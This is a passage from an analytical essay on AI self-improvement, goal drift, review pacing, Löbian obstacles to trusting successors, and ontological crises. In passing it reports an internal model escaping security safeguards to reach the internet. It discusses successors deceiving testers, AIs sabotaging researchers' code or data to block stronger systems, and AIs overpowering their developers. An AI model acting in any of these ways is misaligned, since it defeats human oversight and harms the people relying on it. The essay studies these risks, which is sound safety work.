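Wu and colleagues therefore make the tests progressively stricter. They cap the total error probability over the system's whole life at δ, and allow test number *k* an error probability of δ/[*k*(*k*+1)]. With δ at 5 percent, the allowed error probability is 2.5 percent for the first test, 0.83 percent for the second and about 0.05 percent for the tenth. These allowances never add up to more than δ, so the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5 percent, even if the system runs forever.

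The stricter tests require more evaluations and miss some real improvements. In one simulation, the system tuned the settings of a numerical method. When it checked each change only briefly, it accepted at least one worthless or harmful change in 76.5 percent of 2,000 runs. With the full procedure it never did, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. A plain 5 percent test for each change did just as well here with slightly fewer evaluations. With up to 512 observations, the chance of detecting one modest gain was 29 percent at a 5 percent error level and under 5 percent at the level used for the tenth test. Under some conditions on the evidence, the expected number of accepted changes is finite, so the system eventually stops improving.

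The guarantee also covers only the objective the designers declared. If the hospital declares its monthly quality score to be the objective, the procedure will reliably accept changes that raise the score, even if they harm patients. Wu and colleagues also assume that no candidate can rewrite the evaluator or the record of how much of the error allowance the system has used. The system therefore must not be allowed to change the part of itself that checks for improvement.

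A system that had drifted could not use its own judgement to find out what it had lost. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a group of language models that train only on text they generate themselves. It represents the human standard of safety as an ideal distribution of outputs, and measures how much information the models contain about that distribution. If each version depends only on the one before it, this information can stay the same or fall each round, but it can't rise. Similarly, photocopying a photocopy can't restore a word that an earlier copy blurred.

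The paper's subtitle claims that safety is "always vanishing" in such societies, which is stronger than this result. A perfect copy loses nothing, and a system that archived its first version would keep all the information in that version. The practical danger comes from finite samples. Suppose that a model's good behaviour in some rare situation appears in one of every 10,000 texts it writes, and its successor trains on 5,000 of them. The chance that the training set contains no example is about 61 percent, and the successor may then lose the behaviour. An archive would help people notice this, but it could not correct a mistake already in the first version, because that takes information from outside the loop.

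### What speed adds

Speed matters only if someone is correcting the errors along the way. Otherwise, fifty cycles that each lose 5 percent of a goal's fidelity do the same damage in a week as in a decade.

Suppose a system's goal drifts by one percentage point per cycle, always in the same direction, and reviewers periodically compare the system with the original goal and remove half of the accumulated drift. If they review it after every cycle, the drift reaches 1 percent before the first review, 1.5 before the second and 1.75 before the third. These peaks approach 2 percent, where each review removes as much drift as the next cycle adds. If they review it every twenty cycles, the first three peaks are 20, 30 and 35 percent, and the peaks approach 40.

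In general, the peak settles at *md*/*r*, where *m* is the number of cycles between reviews, *d* is the drift per cycle and *r* is the share of accumulated drift that a review removes. Faster cycles don't change *d*, but they raise *m* if the review schedule stays the same. If a laboratory reviews once a month and goes from one cycle a month to twenty, the peak rises from 2 percent to 40 percent. If reviews speed up by the same factor as the cycles, the peak doesn't change.

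Reviewing every cycle doesn't solve the problem if the reviewers have no more time in total. If they spread the same monthly effort over twenty short reviews, and each removes 2.5 percent of the accumulated drift, one twentieth of the previous share, the drift again peaks at 40 percent. In practice, reviewers probably find more in the first hours of a review than in the last, so frequent short reviews may do somewhat better, but only up to a point. The amount of effective correction per cycle is what matters.

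Reviewers may also miss some drift. If they can't detect one tenth of each cycle's drift, that tenth builds up without limit and reaches 20 percentage points after 200 cycles, however often they look. Faster cycles reach that point sooner, but better inspection methods can delay or prevent it.

A laboratory can also speed up by making each cycle bigger, which may well raise *d*. If one large cycle causes as much drift as twelve small ones, the goal ends up in much the same place, because a single loss of 12 percent leaves 88 percent of the fidelity and twelve losses of 1 percent leave about 89 percent. But with small cycles, the laboratory has twelve opportunities to stop and check for drift.

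### Anthropic's pacing measures

In late 2026, the speed of improvement cycles relative to review became a matter of company policy. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". On November 30, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted the time to strengthen security and improve alignment, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). No incident had prompted the delay, whereas OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to *Anthropic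 CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

The second measure is a waiting period, which Anthropic is adopting as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, meaning self-improvement without human intervention or understanding. He suggests a legal waiting period that would start at 60 to 90 days and could be lengthened by a qualified agency.

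The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Pretraining stops for those weeks, but the rest of the research continues. If Anthropic kept up the waiting period throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

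Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep using the best AI system that has finished its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one. Since both sets of estimates come from one model of AI progress, their agreement is not independent confirmation, and Lifland notes that the range of possible outcomes is wide.

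The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) reaches a similar verdict with much simpler arithmetic in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, where he calls the 14-day offer inadequate. He assumes, which he considers optimistic, that six more generations of Claude will follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, so six waits of 14 days would total twelve weeks.

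How much this matters depends on how long it would take to make such systems safe. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock answer that his proposals would not delay those capabilities by a year. Lifland thinks even a year or two would be far too short. He expects making the risk very small to take many years of slowdown, probably with international coordination, and he favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

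But a waiting period can also be judged by how much correction it allows, as well as by how long it delays superintelligence. The drift model depends on the amount of correction in each cycle, and a short wait could increase that considerably even if it hardly changed the date of any milestone. If reviewers used the 14 days to examine every new model before it helped build the next one, there would be only one cycle between reviews. Continuing research with the previous model would not undermine this, because that model would already have passed its own review. The six-week delay, by contrast, gives Anthropic time to improve its methods once, which could make later reviews more effective, but it does not guarantee a review in any later cycle.

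The 14-day commitment restricts what Anthropic may do with a new model but doesn't specify what anyone must check in the meantime. It also covers only capabilities research, so Anthropic could use a new model during those two weeks to write the safety tests that its successor will have to pass. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) had proposed a stricter version earlier in November. Under that proposal, a developer would file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor, and for a fixed number of days afterwards could use that version only for safety testing.

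That proposal starts with a period of 10 days, which could rise to 90 because more capable models may have problems that short tests are less likely to reveal, for instance when many copies work together or on long tasks. In the drift model, a 14-day review that removes half of the drift from today's models might remove much less from their successors. Peak drift would then rise even if the cycles came no faster and each caused no more drift than before.

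## Whether an agent can trust a successor more capable than itself

An AI deciding whether to hand its work to a smarter successor cannot foresee everything the successor will do, because reviewers cannot fully predict a system more capable than they are. The AI may have strong reasons to want the successor to keep its goals and still be unable to tell whether the successor will.

### Vingean reflection

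MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.) If an agent could predict in detail what a smarter successor would do, it would already be as smart as the successor, so the agent has to judge the successor in more abstract terms.

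People have had good reason to trust a more capable machine in simple cases. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations. *Vingean reflection* says this gave them a justified but abstract belief that Deep Blue was trying to win and reasoned effectively to that end. They had some advantages that the builder of a seed AI lacks, since the rules of chess define winning and Deep Blue did not go on to design other chess computers.

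*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the relationship as a lopsided kind of delegation. Each agent has all the power in one sense, the first because it decides exactly which successor to make, and the successor because it is much more intelligent. Before switching the successor on, the first agent has to establish whatever it wants to be sure of.

### The Löbian obstacle

Mathematical proof looks like the natural tool, since a proof can cover infinitely many cases without listing them. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied how far proof can go in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, goals included, so that the generations repeat like tiles on a floor. When they set up such an agent in the most straightforward way, they found that a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955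 was an obstacle.

Write □P for "P is provable in this system", where the system is any set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem is then

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for every P, because it could then prove every P, including the false ones. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) gives a twelve-line derivation of the theorem, which is summarized below.

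1. Suppose the system proves "if P is provable, then P".
2. Self-reference makes it possible to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".
3. If L is provable, then so is "if L is provable, then P". The system can also confirm that it has a proof of L. From these two it can prove P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
4. By step 1, it follows that if L is provable, then P is true.
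5. But that is just what L states, so the system has now proved L.
6. L is therefore provable, and by step 4 the system has proved P.

This argument holds for any statement P. If P is "0 = 1", a system that proved "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" would also prove that 0 equals 1. A consistent system can therefore prove this kind of claim only for statements it can already prove.

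Suppose a hospital's AI gives a treatment only after proving it safe, and it is building a successor that will follow the same rule with the same proof system. The AI doesn't know which treatments its successor will choose, so it has to reason about all of them at once. It can prove that every treatment the successor gives will have a proof of safety, but to conclude that they are all safe, it has to infer "safe" from "provably safe". By Löb's theorem, it can make that inference for a particular treatment only if it can already prove that treatment safe. It would therefore have to do the successor's work in advance, which it can't do if the successor is smarter.

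The AI can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system than its own. Let S₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let S₁ be S₀ plus the axiom that whatever S₀ proves is true, and let S₂ add the same axiom about S₁. A version that reasons in S₂ can approve a successor that reasons in S₁, which can approve one that reasons in S₀, but the S₀ version cannot approve any successor this way. Starting with a stronger system only delays this, since an AI that began at S₁₀₀ and rebuilt itself every night would reach S₀ in a little over three months. Each version would be able to prove slightly fewer treatments safe than the one before, however much better it was at everything else.

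The agent in this scenario has the motive that Omohundro described, but it can act on that motive only by checking everything itself or by accepting a successor that is in one respect worse. A Gödel machine would have the same trouble with any rewrite whose value depended on trusting the new version's proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but thought that these only partly dealt with the underlying puzzle.

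### The procrastination paradox

Giving the agent complete trust in its successors makes the system inconsistent, by Löb's theorem. Weaker kinds of trust can be consistent, but some of them cause a different failure.

Suppose the hospital's AI has the goal of getting a certain patient vaccinated, with no deadline. Each night's version can vaccinate the patient or leave the job to the next version, but it will leave the job only if it can prove that the patient will be vaccinated. Monday's version reasons that Tuesday's version will either vaccinate the patient or have a proof that a later version will. Because it trusts Tuesday's proofs, it concludes that the patient will be vaccinated either way, and it leaves the job to Tuesday's version. Tuesday's version reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and so does every later version, so the patient is never vaccinated.

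This is the procrastination paradox. A deadline would end the delay in this example, because the last version before it would have to act, but it would not fix the reasoning that led every version to a false conclusion. Each version relied on the next one's confidence, and no vaccination ever took place. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* states the general dilemma: an agent needs some basic trust in its successors, but the strongest ways of providing it lead to contradiction, and weaker ones can lead to endless delay.

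### Partial ways out

*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* names two constructions that avoid both failures at once, parametric polymorphism and the "consistency waterfall". The second is a variant of a device due to Herreshoff, which uses an endless descending sequence of proof systems, each strong enough to justify trust in the next. The post reports that researchers are still dissatisfied with these solutions and have not explained very clearly why. One concern it mentions is how an agent could trust reasoners it finds in its environment, as opposed to ones it has built to a special design.

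*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) starts with a machine that may perform an action once it has verified a statement A. The machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same proof system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly, but it still can't conclude that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it knows the check will succeed.

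One could change the permission so that either a proof of A or a proof that A is provable is enough. This solves the problem with the assistant, but Weaver shows that the problem recurs in other cases. The machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. Or the permission might require something to hold for every number, and the machine might prove that each case is provable without being able to prove that all the cases hold.

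Weaver's solution adds the notion of an "assertible" statement, one that has a perfect rational justification. In his system, anything true is assertible, but the machine may not infer that a statement is true because it is assertible. With this restriction, the system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Letting the machine act on any statement it has shown to be assertible resolves all of these puzzles. Weaver also proved that if the underlying axioms are sound, the system never shows a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible.

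The proviso matters because the machine has to rely on somebody else's assurance that its axioms are sound. It is also allowed to act on A even though it cannot conclude, in general, that what it acts on is true. The safety result is about arithmetic, so before the hospital's AI could use it, somebody would have to turn "this treatment is safe" into an exact mathematical statement. Even a perfect proof would be of little use if the model of the patient were bad.

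Ahrenbach found that the difficulty extends beyond proof to the standard logics that philosophers and game theorists use to describe what an agent knows or believes. Once the agent can consider sentences that refer to themselves, the most popular of these logics produce contradictions, for the same reason that a proof system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. In the leading logic of knowledge, the agent ends up knowing every statement. Ahrenbach constructs two logics that avoid this. He is unwilling to drop the rule that whatever an agent knows is true, so he drops the principle that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. Giving up some of this self-knowledge seems a minor loss, and is probably realistic. But these logics only describe what an agent can consistently believe, and do not provide a method for choosing a successor.

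Another approach replaces proof with estimates. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* considers an agent that expects its future self to choose the best available action and is only approximately right. If its error is at most ε, then under the note's other assumptions no self-modification looks more than ε better to it than leaving itself alone. It is encouraging that the error does not grow, given the exponential losses of the previous section. But the error bound has to hold for every modification the agent might consider, including those that would make it far more intelligent, after which its choices are hardest for it to foresee. Removing the obstacle would also require the error to shrink to zero as the agent learned.

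A simpler idea is to limit what can change. A commenter on the post *seeking collaborators* asks how much the Löbian obstacle matters if designers keep some top level of the learning algorithm fixed and let the rest become very powerful. The fixed part would never have to approve a replacement for itself. AI companies already do roughly this, since a new model does not choose its training procedure or its reviewers. The arrangement weakens as companies hand more of that work to models.

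### Goertzel's metagoals

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, expects the adaptable parts of an advanced system to find ways around the fixed ones. He points out that a system that deals with people can ask, bribe or negotiate with them to change what is supposed to be unchangeable. He would rather make the system itself want orderly change by giving it a metagoal, which is a goal about how its other goals may change. Some of his metagoals aim to keep the top-level goals much the same, which he calls goal stability, while others allow them to change at a modest pace, which he calls moderated goal evolution.

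The mathematics treats the system as a probability distribution over its possible states, and one round of self-modification as a function *F* that turns one distribution into the next. The simplest case is when *F* is a contraction, which means that it always brings two distributions closer together:

*d*(*F*(*x*), *F*(*y*)) ≤ *c* · *d*(*x*, *y*), with *c* < 1

Here *d* is a measure of distance. A classical theorem guarantees that repeated rounds then converge to a single fixed point, which another round leaves unchanged. If *c* is 0.8 and the first round moves the system 10 units, the second moves it at most 8, the third at most 6.4, and all the rounds together at most 50. The changes therefore have a finite sum, as the previous section required.

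But 50 units may be a long way. The theorem also implies that the fixed point is the same wherever the system starts, which is a problem for anyone who wants to preserve a particular goal. Two hospital AIs with the same *F*, one that cares about patients and one that cares about the quality score, would end up with the same goal. The starting goal can affect the outcome only by shaping the revision process. So the designers' values would have to be in *F*, and contraction alone does not ensure that they are.

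A related proposal is to give the system a goal that includes improving the goal itself, in keeping with its spirit. Successive versions might then converge like the stages of a fractal drawing, changing a lot at first and very little later. If so, late versions would have reason to trust their successors, which would be near copies of themselves, but the people who wrote the first version may not recognise the result.

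For moderated evolution, Goertzel also uses Schauder's theorem, which guarantees that a fixed point exists under broader conditions but gives no procedure for finding it. Approximate methods can get as close to it as one likes, but they require much more computation and bigger leaps. He describes three versions of each metagoal, in which the metagoal stays constant, evolves gradually, or evolves while the measure of "gradual" evolves too. The third is the most flexible, but it is also where a limit on change could most easily become ineffective, because the system could slowly redefine the unit in which change is measured. He also suggests hybrids, in which a system lets its goals evolve when conditions look favourable and holds them constant when too much is uncertain.

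Goertzel only sketches the proofs. He expects no absolute guarantees and thinks the problem will never be fully solved in any general and realistic way, but he hopes to bias systems strongly toward their makers' guidelines. The limits he sets apply to each round of modification, so they do not limit how far the goals can move over a month with many rounds.

### Testing a successor instead of proving things about it

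Developers test new language models before releasing them rather than proving theorems about them. Critics of MIRI's research have argued that the Löbian obstacle is therefore irrelevant, because people predict their own future behaviour quite well without formal logic, and an AI could do the same by extrapolating from experience.

One argument for requiring formal proof is that extrapolation may not be reliable enough for a very long series of changes. If an AI modified itself a billion times and each change had a one in a million chance of ruining its goals, it should expect about a thousand disasters. For a 99 percent chance of avoiding them all, it would need to keep the risk per change to about one in 100 billion, and perhaps only a formal proof could give it that much confidence. The strength of this argument depends on the number of changes, and companies currently train only a few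 major models a year. Over 50 large cycles, a risk of one in 5,000 per cycle would give the same 99 percent chance, which is still demanding but doesn't obviously require proof.

I think the critics are right about the theorem and wrong about the problem behind it.

Löb's theorem restricts agents that act on proofs, so it does not apply to a laboratory that acts on test results. But the laboratory still has to judge what a successor will do in situations nobody has tested, and there are more of these when the successor is more capable.

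*Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, illustrates a second gap using coding agents that edit their own code and so produce a branching family of versions. Earlier systems of this kind mostly developed the versions with the best scores on programming tests, on the assumption that a good programmer would also produce good successors. The researchers found that a version's score was an unreliable guide to how much its line could still improve, and they recommend judging a version by how its descendants perform. The finding concerns ability, not goals, but the difficulty has the same structure as the one Löb's theorem creates. Trusting a successor includes trusting the choices it will make about the next one, and a test of the successor's own work does not measure those choices.

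A successor may also mislead the tester. Some writers on AI forums conclude from this that no agent can encode its values in something smarter than itself. A smarter system could hide its real goals, or satisfy the letter of any safeguard while defeating its purpose. Reading its code wouldn't resolve this doubt, because understanding a complicated program partly means running it, even if only mentally. On this view, every mechanism for preserving values eventually fails, just as the values of fish did not survive in mammals.

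This argument does not fully establish its conclusion. It gives a good reason not to rely on a finished system's account of itself. But a successor has a motive to deceive only if its goals already differ from its maker's, and the maker chooses the design before the successor exists. Deep Blue's programmers were much weaker chess players than Deep Blue, and they had no trouble making it play to win. The comparison with evolution is also weak, because fish were not trying to pass on their values. The argument does support the narrower conclusion that a maker who gets the goal wrong may be unable to find out afterwards.

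### Whether a cautious AI would decline to improve itself

If aligning a more capable successor is as hard for an AI as it is for people, an AI might prefer to stay as it is. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that the usual reasons for people to fear an AI more capable than themselves also apply to an AI that builds one. Without a reliable way to align the new system, any builder risks creating a powerful competitor.

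Salib imagines an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and which builds a stronger AI to collect steel for them. The stronger AI begins to take apart the hardware the first one runs on. Copying the goal exactly might not help. If the first AI values only the paperclips it makes itself, a copy will value only its own, and the two become rivals. They could avoid this by sharing a single objective, stored in one place. But training may have left the first AI with goals that differ from its official objective, so a successor that served the objective perfectly could still work against those goals. To pass on its actual goals, the first AI would have to find them in its own network, which is one of the hard parts of alignment for people as well.

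Whether an AI would improve itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognizing the danger of a more capable successor, improving itself, and aligning what it builds. Salib thinks they will probably arrive in that order, from easiest to hardest. Most people can follow the argument about the danger, few can do advanced AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. If so, an AI would understand the risk before it could improve itself, and would hold off until it had solved alignment. He predicts that AI progress would level off at around human ability, which would give people a chance to solve alignment first. AIs might even try to stop people from building stronger systems, for instance by corrupting data or adding bugs to researchers' code.

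An AI could also become more capable in less drastic ways. It could run on faster processors, add tools such as a search engine, or make small changes, checking each one and restoring a backup if something went wrong. Salib accepts that some improvements carry less risk, but expects smaller gains from them. He also points out that a version whose goals had changed would not want to restore the backup. The AI could let an older version make that decision, but then a less capable system would again be judging a more capable one.

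How cautious an AI should be about building a successor also depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would achieve 100 units of its goal by staying as it is, 1,000 by building a successor that shared the goal, and nothing by building one that didn't. If it has a 20 percent chance of aligning the successor, building it has an expected value of 200 units, so the AI should go ahead despite the poor odds. But if a year of work on alignment would raise the chance to 80 percent, the expected value would rise to 800 units, and the AI should wait unless the delay would reduce that by more than three quarters. Caution therefore mainly means delaying the successor, and the reason to delay disappears if the AI expects a rival to overtake it, or its developers to replace it, before the year is up.

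frmsaul (2026), in *Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them*, adds another reason why an AI might not wait. People are comfortable only within a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work in a much wider one, and the same may be true of values. A future with almost everything that people care about can still be dreadful if one thing is missing, for example if everyone seems happy but nobody is conscious. An AI with "wider" values would lose much less from a successor whose goals were slightly off. In the numbers above, let a successor with somewhat different goals achieve 900 units instead of nothing. Building it at once is now worth 920 and waiting is worth 980, so the AI should wait only if the delay costs it less than about 6 percent.

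Nobody knows whether machines will have wide values, but frmsaul raises the possibility. This would be bad for people, because an AI with wide tolerances would approve successors quickly and accept a fair amount of change in each. After a few such steps, each acceptable to the AI, its goals could end up outside the narrow range that people can live with.

Salib wrote when GPT-4 was a leading model, and developments since then have so far given his prediction little support. Claude models write most of the code at Anthropic, including code for building later models, and the company's figures show no sign that they are reluctant. This is a weak test of the prediction, because the company decides when to train the next model and it is unclear whether today's models have lasting goals that a successor could threaten.

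Paul Christiano, who helped refine the tiling results in 2012 and now heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Some people hope that AIs will solve alignment themselves during the intelligence explosion (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). A cautious AI would have its own reasons to look for a solution, but its solution would keep its successors faithful to its own goals. That helps people only if those goals were acceptable to begin with.

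The speed of self-improvement would then depend partly on what the agent values and foresees. An agent has reason to slow down if it cares about the distant future and can't yet vouch for a successor, but not if it heavily discounts the future, doesn't foresee the danger, or is indifferent to its successors' goals. Where several systems compete, those that do least to preserve their goals would tend to improve fastest.

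## How growing ability can change what a goal means

A successor can inherit a goal word for word and still act on it differently. For example, a hospital's AI might keep a patient in a permanent coma with perfect organs once it became able to. An agent's motive to protect its goal doesn't prevent this, because nobody has proposed a change to the goal that the agent could reject.

### When the goal's terms drop out of the model

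An agent plans with a model of the world, and its goal has to refer to something in that model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) asked what happens when the agent replaces the model with a better one. One of his examples is an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects. It then can't plan toward its goal until it translates the goal into the new model's terms. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean the agent's model.

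An agent whose goal concerns only its own inputs, such as a reward signal, avoids the crisis because its possible inputs stay the same whatever model it adopts. De Blanc found this solution unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, not about the signal.

His own method keeps the old utility function, *U*, and looks for a map φ (phi) from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. A new state *s* then gets the utility

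*U*(φ(*s*))

The map may match one new state with several old ones, each with some probability. The new state's utility is then the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. De Blanc tests a map by translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting what some action would do there, and translating the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also lead the agent to expect the same observations. De Blanc makes these comparisons in both directions, using a second map from old to new, and a program adjusts both maps to reduce the total mismatch.

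He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of the program was as follows.

| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
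| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, so the agent walks to the right end, as almost anyone would want it to.

It helps that the agent can see when it has reached the end. If it had instead wanted to stand on the second of the four squares, the same map would give the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, so the agent would choose the new second square. But if the programmer picked the old square because it was a third of the way along, the right spot now lies between those two squares, and neither model contains the programmer's reason. The same problem could arise in the hospital. If the early model described patients only by blood pressure and infections, the old state that best matches a coma patient with perfect organs may well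 be "healthy", and the translated goal would give the coma the highest score.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one agent's concepts must translate into those of another agent that has learned a different model of the same environment. Roughly, a concept qualifies if it can be inferred from each of several separate parts of the world and accounts for whatever those parts have in common. The temperature of a room comes close, since a thermometer at either end gives about the same reading. This may be part of why physicists could keep the concept of temperature when they gave up the classical atom.

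The theorems tolerate small violations of the conditions, and the paper points to signs that different minds do form similar concepts. For instance, people can talk to one another, and neural networks contain much structure that people can interpret. It is less clear that "healthy" is such a concept. A patient's records, family and own account usually agree about whether the patient is healthy, but in the coma example they don't.

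How much the two models differ matters more here than how quickly the agent moved from one to the other. De Blanc required that nearly identical models get a nearly exact match, so a small upgrade should disturb the goal only a little. Many small upgrades could still do damage, because translation errors can add up. In the corridor, translating an inner square to the new model and back recovers the same square only about 85 percent of the time, while the ends are always recovered. Speed matters if the agent has to act before anyone has checked the translation. De Blanc suggested avoiding this time pressure by translating the goal into a whole family of possible models before switching the agent on, but this works only if the programmers can foresee what kind of model it will end up with.

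A system can also change the world that its goal refers to. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that widely used language models alter what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean in practice, since being helpful in a world full of AI-generated misinformation is different from being helpful in a world without it. On this account, retraining on new data can correct for changed statistics, but not for a changed concept. That seems too strong, because one could equally call it the same concept with new applications, and people often extend old concepts to new circumstances. But someone has to work out how the concept applies, and a system that transforms its surroundings in a month leaves much less time for that than one that takes ten years.

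### Options that nobody tested

A goal can also go wrong while its terms stay clear. Suppose the hospital's AI aims for good readings on the monitors. As long as it has only ordinary treatments, it has to make patients well to get good readings, so the goal works. It stops working when the AI learns to produce good readings without making patients well.

Having more options is not a problem in itself. Suppose the true values of the options follow a bell curve, and the AI sees only a score, which is the true value plus an error with the same spread. If it picks the top score among 10 options, its choice will on average be better than a typical option by 1.1 standard deviations of the true values. With 1,000 options, the average gain rises to 2.3. On average, half of the winner's apparent lead is error, but the other half is real, so the more capable AI does better.

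Now suppose that one option in a thousand scores higher than any ordinary option but has a disastrous true value. An AI that can find 10 options has a 1 percent chance of finding such an option, and one that can find 1,000 has a 63 percent chance. Results tend to improve with ability until the AI finds one of these options, and then they collapse, even though its goal has not changed.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) explains how pursuing a bad goal very capably can be far worse than acting at random. Most conceivable arrangements of the world are worth almost nothing to people, and the present one is much better than a typical one. An agent that follows an arbitrary rule of behaviour will probably leave most of it in place. But suppose a superintelligent robot maximises a reward function that contains no information about what people value, such as a randomly initialised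 neural network that scores images. It would do everything in its power to produce the highest-scoring images, and the result might look nothing like the present world. This is an extreme case, because the reward functions that developers use contain a lot of information about people's values, but it is still unclear how much is enough for a much more capable agent.

Developers cannot safely test in advance some of the options an AI gains as it becomes more capable. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky gives the example of being able to overpower its programmers. A weaker system never has that option, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how a stronger one would act. Developers can create a similar situation in a toy setting, but he expects that training an AI not to take over in that setting would produce only fixes that later fail.

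An AI's options depend on how capable it is, while the speed of its gains affects how many new options appear between one round of tests and the next. Yudkowsky expects a fast gain to break many of the assumptions behind a system's good behaviour at about the same time, so its developers would have to diagnose several failures at once. Slower progress helps less with the risk that the AI will overpower its developers, because the first real test of whether it would do so is dangerous whenever it comes.

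### Motives that conflict

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the assumption that an intelligent agent has one overriding goal. It argues that an agent could not cope with a complex world if a single rigid goal determined all its decisions. On this view, intelligent agents have many values, which different situations trigger and which often conflict. Language models train on texts that contain a great diversity of such values. If this is right, an AI that cares only about paperclips is unlikely. But an AI with many values has to deal with the conflicts between them, and a more capable AI can think more about how to do so.

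Suppose a hospital's AI has three equally strong motives and is choosing a general policy for dying patients. The policy it chooses may depend on the order in which it thinks about those motives.

| Motive | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Intensive treatment | Hospice care | Going home |
| Comfort | Hospice care | Going home | Intensive treatment |
| Independence | Going home | Intensive treatment | Hospice care |

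The system compares two policies at a time, keeps the one that two of the three motives favour, and drops the other for good. If it first compares intensive treatment with hospice care, it keeps intensive treatment, then drops that for going home. If it starts with hospice care and going home, it ends up with intensive treatment. If it starts with going home and intensive treatment, it ends up with hospice care. Whichever policy it considers last wins, though the motives and the facts are the same each time.

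If the AI then adopts the winning policy as its goal, its tendency to preserve its goals will protect a result that depended on the order in which it happened to settle the conflicts. An AI that scored all three policies on every motive and added up the scores would avoid this. The order matters only because the AI settles the conflicts one at a time, which seems natural for a system that has to act while it is still working out its goals.

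*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay by a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an AI whose training has made it want both to do things that seem nice and to make people psychologically dependent on it. The AI may notice the second desire and reject it. It may also reject niceness, or merge the two into a new trait that develops differently from either. The outcome depends on the AI's current desires, so it settles at a "fixed point of its current goals", and nothing outside it moves the result toward what its trainers intended.

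A motive can also fail to influence a decision because nothing brings it to mind at the time. People writing moral philosophy often leave out fun, though they care about it a good deal in daily life. Similarly, an AI designing its successor might consider its motives about efficiency and good tools but overlook the ones that usually come up when it talks to patients. Over many generations, the motives most likely to survive are those that help with almost any task, such as gathering resources. The AI might notice this change and stop it, or it might regard it as moral progress. People who came to abhor slavery also changed their values partly through reflection, and they don't want the old ones back.

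Rapid change can force an agent to apply its values to unfamiliar situations before it has thought those values through in familiar ones. It can also leave people too little time to point out considerations the agent has neglected. Speed alone does not decide the outcome, though, because slow reflection can go just as badly wrong.

### The argument for a sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, combined several of these worries into a forecast he called the "sharp left turn".

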